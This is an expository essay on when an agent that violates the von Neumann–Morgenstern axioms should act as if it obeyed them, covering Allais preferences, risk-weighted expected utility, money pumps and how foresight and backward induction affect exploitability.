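# When an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms should act as if it obeyed them

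## What does it mean to violate the axioms, and to act as if one obeyed them?

Decision theory studies how an agent (usually a person, but possibly anything that can deliberate and act) should choose, given its beliefs and desires. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under risk, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. It then adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of conditions on preferences, called axioms, and showed that an agent who satisfies them always chooses as if it were doing this calculation. Many people violate the axioms, and some philosophers and economists think that some of these violations are reasonable.

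Even if an agent's violation of the axioms is reasonable, someone who knows its preferences may be able to exploit it with a money pump. This is a series of offers, each acceptable when made, that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free. The agent could respond by behaving like an expected-utility maximiser. It could also keep its unusual preferences and protect itself in other ways, such as by looking ahead, sticking to plans or choosing trading partners carefully. To compare these responses, we need a fairly exact account of what violating the axioms involves and what "behaving like a maximiser" would mean for an agent that is not one.

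### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theory concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. A final outcome includes everything the agent cares about. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes, but the theory assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probabilities, so a 50% chance of a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $100 is the same as a 25% chance of $100.

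The basic relation is "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A; it is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A is at least as preferred as B or B is at least as preferred as A.
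- Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: A is at least as preferred as B if and only if a lottery yielding A with probability p (above zero) and C otherwise is at least as preferred as one yielding B with probability p and C otherwise.

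Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people would deny that they would risk their lives for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Independence requires the agent to compare two lotteries only where they differ. Most of the controversy over risk is about this axiom.

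### What the theorem proves

Write the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ as

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

By the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

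An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory shows how preferences over lotteries fix utilities. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4. The axioms guarantee that utilities found in this way are consistent with one another.

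The VNM theorem shows only that an agent who obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising the expected value of a utility function u. The agent need not calculate anything or want to maximise u. The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms, which need a separate justification. Nor does it have any bearing on exploitation. As Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems*, it makes no reference to dominated strategies (strategies worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none). Thornley is criticising writers on AI safety who habitually cite the VNM theorem and its relatives as proof that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to pursue such strategies. There are arguments for that conclusion, but they rely on further assumptions about how agents choose over time, which one can dispute without disputing any theorem.

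### Three ways of breaking the axioms

An agent whose preferences over lotteries violate at least one axiom is a non-EU agent. The violations differ a good deal in kind.

Preferences that run in a circle violate transitivity. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers less sugar, for the sake of her health, unless she can taste the difference, in which case she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, since the utility of one lump would have to be higher than itself.

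Other preferences have gaps. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether the agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent would now prefer the egg, because any improvement breaks a tie. If the agent still has no preference between the improved egg and the album, even though it prefers the improved egg to the plain one, then it has a preferential gap and violates completeness.

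Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another. Such a judgement explains a choice, but an agent can also choose without one, so having to pick something doesn't guarantee that its preferences are complete. If preferences were only dispositions to choose, any pick would reveal a preference, and completeness would more or less follow. The judgement view is the natural one here, because if preference and choice were the same thing, it would be hard to describe an agent that acts as if it had preferences it lacks.

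The classic example of violating independence is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It consists of two choices. In the first, the agent can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, it can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

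No utility function yields both choices. Set u($0) = 0, which the theorem permits. Taking the sure million then requires

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), so that u($5m)/u($1m) < 1.1.

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million requires

0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), so that u($5m)/u($1m) > 1.1.

It makes no difference how steeply the value of extra money declines. Someone who values the first million far more than the next four has a reason to take the sure million, but has the same reason to prefer the 11% chance.

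Splitting each lottery into an 89% part and an 11% part shows the clash with independence. In both choices, the 11% part is either $1 million or a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Within each choice, the 89% part is the same for both options. It is $1 million in the choice that includes the sure thing and nothing in the choice between long shots. Independence requires the agent to disregard the 89% part, and so to choose the same 11% part both times.

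A well-known defence of expected utility theory redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is especially bitter, and if "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", the calculation above no longer works. For some people this is probably the right description. But if one may split outcomes without limit, no pattern of choice could violate the theory. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This restriction will not settle every case, because what rationality requires is part of the dispute. The redescription does not help an agent that cares only about how much money it ends up with.

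Someone who gives one outcome infinite value, for example, violates continuity. Such violations play a smaller part in the debate about exploitation, and Gustafsson finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

A fourth kind of behaviour, which economists call ambiguity aversion, often appears alongside these, though strictly it violates the axioms of a different theory. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assigned definite probabilities to the colours, the first preference would mean that they thought red more likely than black, and the second would mean the reverse. This pattern conflicts with the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which derives an agent's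 probabilities from its preferences. In particular, it violates his sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence. The VNM axioms do not cover this case because they take probabilities as given, and here the probabilities of black and yellow are unknown.

### An agent to work with

A convenient example of a non-EU agent with fully specified preferences is one that follows risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed in 2013 and defends as an account of rational preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, the theory is motivated by the fact that people can dislike risk for two different reasons. One person has little use for a second cup of coffee, and so prefers one cup to a coin flip between none and two. Another would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but wants a very valuable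 upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to describe both as people for whom each extra cup is worth less than the last.

Buchak's theory separates the two reasons by adding a risk function r to the utility function. To value a lottery, put its outcomes in order from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is certain to get at least. Then add each step up in utility, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

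REU = u(x₁) + r(probability of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(probability of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r is convex, so that r(p) < p for probabilities between 0 and 1, gains that occur only in the better cases are weighted by less than their probability.

Suppose the example agent has u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = 2, with r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of a gain counts for a quarter of the gain's utility. The 89/10/1 gamble gives at least $1 million with probability 0.99 and $5 million with probability 0.10, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. The sure million is worth 1, so the agent takes it. Of the long shots, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million, which completes the Allais pattern.

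| Lottery | Value to the example agent | Expected utility with the same u |
|---|---|---|
| $1m for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% $1m, 10% $5m, 1% nothing | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% $1m, otherwise nothing | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% $5m, otherwise nothing | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A maximiser with the same utilities would choose the option with a chance of $5 million both times. The example agent chooses differently only when the other option is a sure thing.

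This agent violates only independence. It assigns every lottery a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and because r has no jumps, they also satisfy continuity. Any trouble it gets into must therefore come from its attitude to risk, not from cycles or gaps in its preferences. Agents with gaps need separate treatment.

### Three things "acting as if" can mean

The advice to act as if one maximised expected utility is ambiguous, and the readings differ in what they ask of the agent.

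Acting as if one obeyed the axioms may mean changing one's preferences. The example agent would replace r(p) = p² with r(p) = p, and would then sincerely prefer the 89/10/1 gamble to the sure million. Strictly speaking, it would then be obeying the axioms rather than acting as if it did, since it would have become an expected-utility maximiser. It is doubtful that people can change their attitude to risk at will, and the agent's reasons for changing would have to come from its present preferences.

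It may also mean keeping one's preferences but choosing, across some class of decisions, as a maximiser would. Whether an agent already does this depends on the class. Some maximiser would make each Allais choice taken alone, but no maximiser would make both. The example agent also matches a maximiser, without changing any of its choices, across all lotteries that offer a single prize, $1 million or $5 million, with some probability p and nothing otherwise. It values these at p² for the smaller prize and 2p² for the larger. Taking square roots leaves the order unchanged and gives p and √2 × p, which are the expected utilities for someone with u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = √2. The two differ once the class includes the 89/10/1 gamble, which the maximiser values at about 1.03 and takes over the sure million, while the agent declines it. So a claim that some non-EU agent "behaves like an expected-utility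 maximiser" is incomplete unless it specifies the decisions and the utility function.

Finally, it may mean binding oneself to a maximising rule. The agent picks a utility function in advance, here called a stand-in utility function, and maximises its expectation even when the agent would prefer another option. If the example agent bound itself to maximise the expectation of its own u, it would have to take the 89/10/1 gamble while still preferring the sure million. The stand-in need not be the agent's own u (the single-prize lotteries already suggested a different function), and following it can leave the agent worse off by its own standards.

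"Conforming" here means choosing as some expected-utility maximiser would, whatever one's own preferences are. An agent can conform because it has bound itself to do so, or because its own preferences happen to produce the same choices. It can also restrict its choices without adopting a maximising rule. Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. This policy leaves the gaps in place and uses no utility function.

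### Choices spread over time

Exploitation takes several steps, and the standard way to describe sequences of choices is a decision tree. The tree has choice nodes, where the agent selects a branch, and chance nodes, where a random event determines the branch. Each path ends in a final outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will choose at every choice node it could reach while following the plan. Since the branches at chance nodes have probabilities, each plan amounts to a lottery over final outcomes.

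The Allais lotteries fit into a small tree that begins with a chance node. With probability 0.89 the agent receives $1 million. With probability 0.11 it reaches a choice node, where it can take $1 million or a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Planning to take the million amounts to $1 million for certain, and planning to gamble amounts to the 89/10/1 gamble. Before the chance event, the example agent therefore prefers the plan of taking the million, by 1 to 0.9901. But if it reaches the choice node and considers only what is still possible there, the million is worth 1 and the lottery is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it now prefers to gamble. Its preferences lack dynamic consistency, which is agreement between what an agent plans to do at a later point and what it prefers when it gets there.

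Decision theorists distinguish several ways of handling such a conflict, including naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. A naive agent takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. It sets out for the sure million and ends up gambling. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. It foresees that it will gamble, so it values its position at 0.9901 from the start and would gladly swap it for a guaranteed million. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out even against its later preferences. At the choice node, it takes the million even though it would rather gamble.

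## How can someone exploit an agent that violates the axioms?

### The pump for cyclic preferences

The most familiar money pump works on preferences that run in a circle. Take the coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one, and suppose she starts with a one-lump cup. In the standard version of the pump, which Gustafsson sets out in *Money-Pump Arguments*, an exploiter makes her three offers, one after another:

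1. She can swap her one-lump cup for a three-lump cup. She prefers three lumps to one, so she accepts.
2. She can swap the three-lump cup for a two-lump cup. She prefers two lumps to three, so she accepts again.
3. For a penny, she can swap the two-lump cup for a one-lump cup. If her preference for one lump over two is worth a penny to her, she accepts.

She now has the cup she started with and a penny less. Every trade gave her something she preferred to what she was holding, but she would have been better off refusing all three.

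The last trade works only if the agent will pay to get what it prefers. An agent might prefer one cup to another and still refuse to pay anything for it, and then the exploiter would earn nothing. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This version is the same as X except that the agent has less of something it cares about. That something need not be money, and an agent that doesn't care about money isn't irrational to give it away. The assumption is doubtful for an agent that cares only about things that come in indivisible units, because it might value having X instead of Y less than it values the smallest coin. The exploiter could then charge a small chance of losing a coin. This would bring in money only some of the time, but the exploiter would still risk nothing.

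The exploiter can also charge for every trade. Gustafsson retells a 1955 example from Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a candidate could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when it means $500 less in salary, but the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. The candidate starts with an offer of the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to change it to the assistant professorship, $20 to change that to the associate professorship, and $20 to get the original offer back. The candidate has then lost $60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

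The problem is that the agent follows a dominated strategy, since it gives up something it cares about to get back what it already had. The loss need not be money, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Risk*, a chapter of his lecture notes.

The coffee drinker considers each trade as if it were the only choice she would make, which decision theorists call myopic choice. A naive chooser compares whole plans before taking the first step, but she can lose her penny too. Because her preferences are circular, no plan is best, so she needs some other rule for picking one. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option only if some available alternative is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. This rule excludes the plan of paying for the one-lump cup, because keeping that cup for free meets both conditions. But it allows her to aim for the two-lump cup, which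 she gets by accepting the first two trades. When the exploiter then offers one lump for a penny, the free one-lump cup is no longer available, so she pays.

### Strong pumps and weak pumps

How much an exploiter can take depends on whether the money pump can be repeated. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Money pumping* (2009), on which axioms protect against which kinds of exploitation, distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns both parties to the same assets and lotteries they started with, and no lottery comes due during the trades. A weak pump returns the agent to the position it would have been in if it had never traded, but a lottery may have come due along the way.

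The coffee pump is strong, meaning that the exploiter can keep repeating the cycle, charging a penny each time, until the agent runs out of money or its preferences change. A weak pump works only once per set-up, because each run uses up a lottery. The exploiter then has to wait for another suitable lottery, which may come along regularly or never.

Armstrong showed that an agent with complete, continuous and consistent preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if those preferences are transitive. "Consistent" here means that the agent doesn't reverse a preference just because someone words the options differently.

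Transitivity protects the agent from a strong pump, which needs a closed chain of lotteries. The agent likes each lottery in the chain at least as much as the next, and the last at least as much as the first. Somewhere in the chain it strictly prefers a lottery S to the next one, T, and the exploiter charges it there. But by transitivity, following the chain from T round to S, the agent likes T at least as much as S. This contradicts its strict preference for S, so a transitive agent has no such chain.

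Suppose transitivity fails: the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but doesn't like A at least as much as C. By completeness, it strictly prefers C to A. An exploiter can move it from A to C for a fee, then from C to B and back to A. The agent may be indifferent about the last two trades and might refuse them. Armstrong proposes that the exploiter add a tiny trinket to any offer that would leave the agent indifferent, and get the trinkets back later.

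The result about weak pumps also assumes transitivity. An agent with consistent, complete, continuous and transitive preferences is immune to weak pumps if and only if it satisfies independence. Armstrong's proof uses an equivalent form of independence. Suppose one lottery gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and a second gives B with probability p and D otherwise. If the agent prefers the first lottery to the second, it must prefer A to B or C to D.

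Suppose an agent that satisfies this condition holds the lottery over B and D, and trades it for the lottery over A and C because it prefers that lottery. Then A is better than B or C is better than D, so at least one result of the draw leaves the agent strictly better off than if it had not traded. After that result, the exploiter could return the agent to what it would have had only by persuading it to accept something worse, which it will refuse to do. The other result may leave the agent worse off, as any gamble may, but the exploiter can't guarantee a profit.

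An agent that violates the condition prefers the lottery between A and C to the lottery between B and D, even though it likes B at least as much as A and D at least as much as C. Suppose it holds the lottery between B and D. The exploiter offers a binding contract to trade B for A, or D for C, after the draw. The agent prefers the resulting lottery, so it pays for the contract. After the exchange, the exploiter offers to reverse it. The agent likes what it gave up at least as much as what it now holds, so it agrees (if it is indifferent, the exploiter adds a trinket). It ends up with what it would have had without the contract, minus the fee.

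Armstrong later added that this half of the proof doesn't need continuity, so someone can use a weak pump to exploit an agent that violates independence even if the agent also violates continuity.

### The independence pump at work

The example agent, whose risk function is r(p) = p², violates independence but not transitivity, so no strong pump works on it, though a weak pump does.

Let E be an event with a probability of 11%. If E doesn't occur, the agent gets $1 million. If E occurs, it gets a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Together, these outcomes make up the 89/10/1 gamble, which the agent values at 0.9901.

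Before anyone knows whether E will occur, the exploiter offers the agent a contract that replaces the gamble with $1 million if E occurs. With the contract, the agent would have $1 million for certain, which it values at 1. A fee that lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount also lowers the agent's valuation by that amount, so the agent will pay any fee below 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099. Suppose the exploiter charges 0.005.

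If E does not occur, the agent gets the $1 million that it would have got anyway, and has lost 0.005. If E occurs, the exploiter offers to cancel the exchange for a fee. The agent now considers only what is still possible. It values the gamble at about 1.653 and the million at 1, so it will pay any fee below 0.653. If the exploiter charges 0.1, the agent has its original gamble back and has lost 0.105 in total.

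| What happens | Probability | Utility without trading | Utility after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| E fails | 0.89 | 1 | 0.995 |
| E occurs and the gamble wins | 0.10 | 2 | 1.895 |
| E occurs and the gamble loses | 0.01 | 0 | −0.105 |

The agent does worse in every row. The table uses only its utilities for final outcomes, so it doesn't matter how the agent weighs risk. Any agent that prefers more utility to less would choose the left column.

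An expected-utility maximiser might buy the contract or might buy the gamble back, but it would not pay for both. Before the draw, the gain from the contract is

0.11 × [u($1m) − expected utility of the gamble],

since the two positions differ only if E occurs. After E occurs, the gain from keeping the million is the part in square brackets. The two gains have the same sign, so a maximiser that pays to get rid of the gamble won't pay to have it back. For the example agent the signs differ. Before the draw, giving up the gamble removes the only chance of getting nothing, and the agent gives that a good deal of weight. Once E has occurred, the same exchange gives up a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

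The exploit works only if the agent starts in the right position. An agent that starts with $1 million for certain would refuse to trade it for the gamble before the draw. If E then occurred, the agent would pay to make that trade, but it would end up with something it didn't have before.

Armstrong builds on an earlier example in which the trades run in the opposite direction. In *The Allais Paradox*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines someone who prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but also prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. At noon, the roll of a hundred-sided die gives the game a 34% chance of continuing. If it continues, the player gets $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before noon, A offers a 34% chance of $24,000 and B offers a 33% chance of $27,000, so the player pays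 a penny to move the switch to B. If the game continues, A now offers $24,000 for certain, so the player pays another penny to move it back. If the game ends at noon, the player has still wasted the first penny.

After E occurs, Yudkowsky's player prefers the safe option and the example agent prefers the gamble, but an exploiter can take advantage of either. Before knowing whether E will occur, someone with Allais preferences chooses the safe option when they would get $1 million if E does not occur, and the gamble when they would get nothing. A strict preference for either option after E occurs must therefore conflict with one of those earlier choices, and the exploiter uses the set-up in which it does.

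### What the proofs assume about foresight

Both of Armstrong's results describe an agent that accepts any offer at least as good as what it now holds. This requires a good deal of short-sightedness:

- The agent judges each trade by what it would hold immediately afterwards, as if no further offers were coming.
- It doesn't predict its own later choices, or doesn't take the predictions into account.
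- Once a draw has taken place, it compares the remaining options just as it would have compared them if nothing else had ever been possible.

Armstrong concedes that an agent that violates independence can foresee the money pump and compensate for it, and may then behave as if it satisfied independence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made the same point about the switch, asking why an agent would pay to move it before noon if it knew it would pay to move it back.

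In a comment on Armstrong's post, another reader challenged the third assumption. If an agent's preferences violate independence, its preference between the million and the gamble might depend on what else could have happened. The example agent might still prefer the million after E occurs because it had arranged to have a million for certain. It would then refuse to pay for the gamble. The exploiter would collect only the first fee, and the agent would have received the certainty it wanted in return. An agent like this gives up separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what is still possible.

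Knowing about the offers is not enough if the agent doesn't use the knowledge. Suppose that the exploiter tells the example agent about both trades and both fees at the start. The agent can then compare three plans:

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Refuse the contract | 0.9901 |
| Buy the contract and keep the million if E occurs | 0.995 |
| Buy the contract and buy the gamble back if E occurs | 0.982 |

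A naive agent sets out to buy the contract and keep the million, since that plan looks best. When E occurs it changes its mind, and so carries out the plan that it ranked last. A sophisticated agent predicts this. It sees that buying the contract would really leave it with 0.982, and refuses. (Gustafsson constructs other pumps that are meant to work even on agents with foresight.)

### Why the exploiter need not know more than the agent

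Someone who knows which horse will win a race can take money from an expected-utility maximiser by betting against it. The maximiser loses because it lacks information, so the loss doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with its preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the exploiter in a money-pump argument use no information the agent lacks, and that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. He mentions a less demanding proposal by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which requires only that the exploiter behave as the agent expects.

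The independence pump can meet the stricter requirement. The exploiter doesn't know whether E will occur and doesn't need to, because the agent pays in either case. The exploiter does have to know the agent's preferences, but the agent knows those too. The probabilities, offers and fees can all be public. Even if someone explains the scheme to a naive agent, it will still lose as long as it keeps choosing naively.

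By the same standard, the usual coffee pump is a poor argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. If the coffee drinker has not heard about the later offers, ignorance may explain her loss. If she has, she can foresee that taking the two-lump cup leads to paying for the one-lump cup, so she would stop after the first trade, with three lumps and all her money.

### What a pump proves

A money pump proves that a specific sequence of offers can lead an agent with a particular starting position, set of preferences and way of choosing to a sure loss. It doesn't show how likely the agent is to receive those offers, which is an empirical question.

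Even an agent with cyclic preferences may avoid exploitation if it is offered a wide enough range of options. One of Armstrong's readers cited the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who pointed out that such an agent may have a favourite among lotteries over its options, even though it has no favourite among the options themselves. The coffee drinker might like a ticket with an equal chance of each cup at least as much as any particular cup. If she could get this ticket and keep it, she would have no reason to start trading. Armstrong replied that he could still pump her if he were the only trader and offered only the three cups, though he granted that these conditions were restrictive.

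One can also doubt whether the agent has lost anything. A reader of Yudkowsky's post would gladly have paid both pennies, and compared them to insurance premiums, which people don't regret when they stay healthy. But people who buy insurance keep it until the danger has passed, whereas the agent in the example pays for protection against the gamble and then, if E occurs, pays again to give it up just when it would have taken effect. The comparison works better if the agent values peace of mind while it waits. Armstrong accepts that the exploiter could then be described as selling relief from worry. In that case, the final outcomes should include the relief, which the table of losses leaves out. The table is still correct for an agent that cares only about how much money it ends up with.

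Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps support only conditional advice: an agent that is going to decide about offers one at a time should satisfy the axioms that protect it. The pumps work on agents that decide about each offer separately, when it arrives. An agent that settled its responses to all the offers in a single decision would reject any combination of trades that lost money in every state, provided it understood the situation and preferred being better off to being worse off. But Rabinowicz thinks that deciding everything together often has drawbacks over time, and is sometimes impossible because people can't always bind their future selves.

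## Is foresight enough to protect the agent?

An agent that knows which offers are coming can work out how it would respond to each, starting with the last. Decision theorists call this backward induction, and it is how sophisticated agents choose. The agent begins at the final choice nodes of the decision tree, where it has no later choices to predict, and asks what it would prefer there. It then moves back a step, treats each option as leading to whatever it would go on to choose, and repeats this until it reaches the first node.

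### How backward induction stops the simple pumps

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to money-pump arguments in 1986. He wrote that someone with cyclic preferences who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) uses backward induction to make this objection precise. If the coffee drinker knows about all three offers and reasons this way, she stops after the first trade and keeps the three-lump cup.

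No pump of this design can hurt a sophisticated agent. Refusing the first offer ends the series and lets the agent keep what it has. The agent correctly predicts where accepting would lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that result to what it has.

### Paying to remove an option or to avoid information

In the independence pump, a sophisticated example agent declines the contract because it expects to buy the gamble back if E occurs. It keeps its original position, worth 0.9901.

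But the agent would rather have $1 million for certain, and the contract would have provided this if the agent could have trusted itself to keep the million. If the contract were binding, so that nobody could sell the gamble back, the agent would pay any fee below 0.0099 for it, and so would pay to remove an option that nobody could force it to take.

The agent may also pay to avoid free information. Suppose it must choose whether to receive the million or the gamble if E occurs, either before or after finding out whether E has occurred. If it chooses beforehand, it picks the million and has $1 million for certain. If it finds out first, it will pick the gamble when E occurs, which makes its position worth 0.9901. So it would pay up to 0.0099 to choose before finding out. The decision theorist Peter Wakker titled a 1988 article "Non-expected utility as aversion to information". An expected-utility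 maximiser would not pay in either case, because it ranks the million and the gamble the same way before and after E occurs.

An exploiter can profit from this by threatening to make an offer. Suppose the agent starts with $1 million for certain. The exploiter announces that if E occurs, he will offer a free swap of the million for the gamble. He will not make the offer if the agent pays him a fee of 0.005 now.

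The tree begins with a choice between paying and refusing. Paying ends the agent's choices. Refusing leads to a chance node and then, if E occurs, to a choice between the million and the gamble. The agent predicts that it would gamble, so refusing is worth 0.9901. Paying is worth 0.995, so it pays. It could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers, so whatever happens, paying leaves it 0.005 worse off.

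Gustafsson presents this pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* and traces it to the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Katie Steele. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Steele criticises Hammond's argument for the axioms and proposes a related one.

Foresight reduces the possible loss. In the earlier pump, a naive agent could lose about 0.66 if E occurred, whereas a sophisticated agent will never pay as much as 0.0099 to prevent the later offer.

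### An exploiter who repeats his offers

The coffee drinker escaped because refusing an offer ended the series. Rabinowicz's pump removes this way out. The exploiter visits her three times, and if she refuses an offer, he makes the same one at his next visit. The tree has two branches at each visit and eight end points, but her final cup depends only on how many offers she accepts:

| Offers accepted | What she ends up with |
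|---|---|
| None | One lump |
| One | Three lumps |
| Two | Two lumps |
| Three | One lump, minus a penny |

She prefers each row to the row above it, although she also prefers the top row to the bottom one. At the last visit she will accept whatever the exploiter offers, since no more offers will follow. At the second visit she knows this, so she accepts, because accepting will leave her one row further down the table than refusing would. The same reasoning applies at the first visit, so she accepts all three offers and pays a penny for the cup she started with. Rabinowicz proves that this works for cycles of any length and for any number of rounds, provided that the fees never outweigh her preferences.

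The weak point of backward induction is its assumption that she would expect to choose rationally even after an irrational move. If rationality requires her to accept every offer, she can reach the second visit with her original cup only by having made a mistake.

She would avoid paying if she had different expectations. Gustafsson describes a case in which she expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will refuse the next two and be left with three lumps, and that if she refuses the first, she will accept the next two and get two lumps. Since she prefers two lumps to three, she refuses the first offer. Her expectations are consistent with her being rational, because the mistakes she predicts would come only after she had accepted the first offer, which would itself be a mistake given what she predicts.

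So the pump works only if the agent keeps trusting its own rationality despite evidence against it. Rabinowicz thinks that in a short series an agent could dismiss a wrong choice as an isolated slip. But Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that some agents have little confidence in themselves and might lose it after a single slip. Even a fairly confident agent might take two wrong choices in a row as a sign that it tends to choose badly.

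Dougherty's own money pump works whatever the agent expects itself to do. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A trader will make her three offers, each regardless of how she responds to the others: strawberry in exchange for vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Her three choices again give a tree with eight end points, which the table sorts by her responses to the last two offers.

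| Later choices | If she accepts the first offer | If she refuses the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accepts only the second offer | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Accepts only the third offer | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

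In every row, accepting the first offer swaps a pint of vanilla and some money for a pint of strawberry, which is a trade she likes. The other two offers work the same way, so accepting is the better choice each time, whether or not she expects to be rational later. She accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

This argument has two assumptions of its own. The first is that Jones's preferences between flavours do not depend on what else she has, so the pump fails against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive once she has two or more. The second is that the alternatives are divisible, so the pump also fails for the three professorships, of which the candidate can hold only one. Dougherty finds this limitation unsatisfying.

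The other assumption is that her choices do not influence one another. If refusing the first offer would cause her to refuse the rest, and accepting it would cause her to accept the rest, she is choosing between three pints with all her money and three pints with less, so she should refuse. Dougherty replies that the choices will be independent if they don't change her preferences and she decides each time from those preferences alone. But an agent that can make itself stick to a plan need not decide each time from its preferences alone.

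### Pumps that charge at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid relying on how the agent would behave after a mistake. In their pump, accepting an offer ends the series. The coffee drinker again has a one-lump cup, and the exploiter tells her about three offers:

1. She can pay a penny to keep her cup and receive no more offers.
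2. If she refuses, she can swap her cup for a two-lump cup.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for a three-lump cup.

She would take three lumps at the third offer, since she prefers three to one. She would take two lumps at the second offer, since she prefers two to the three she would otherwise get. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between one lump minus a penny and two lumps. She pays the penny, although she could have kept her cup for free by refusing every offer.

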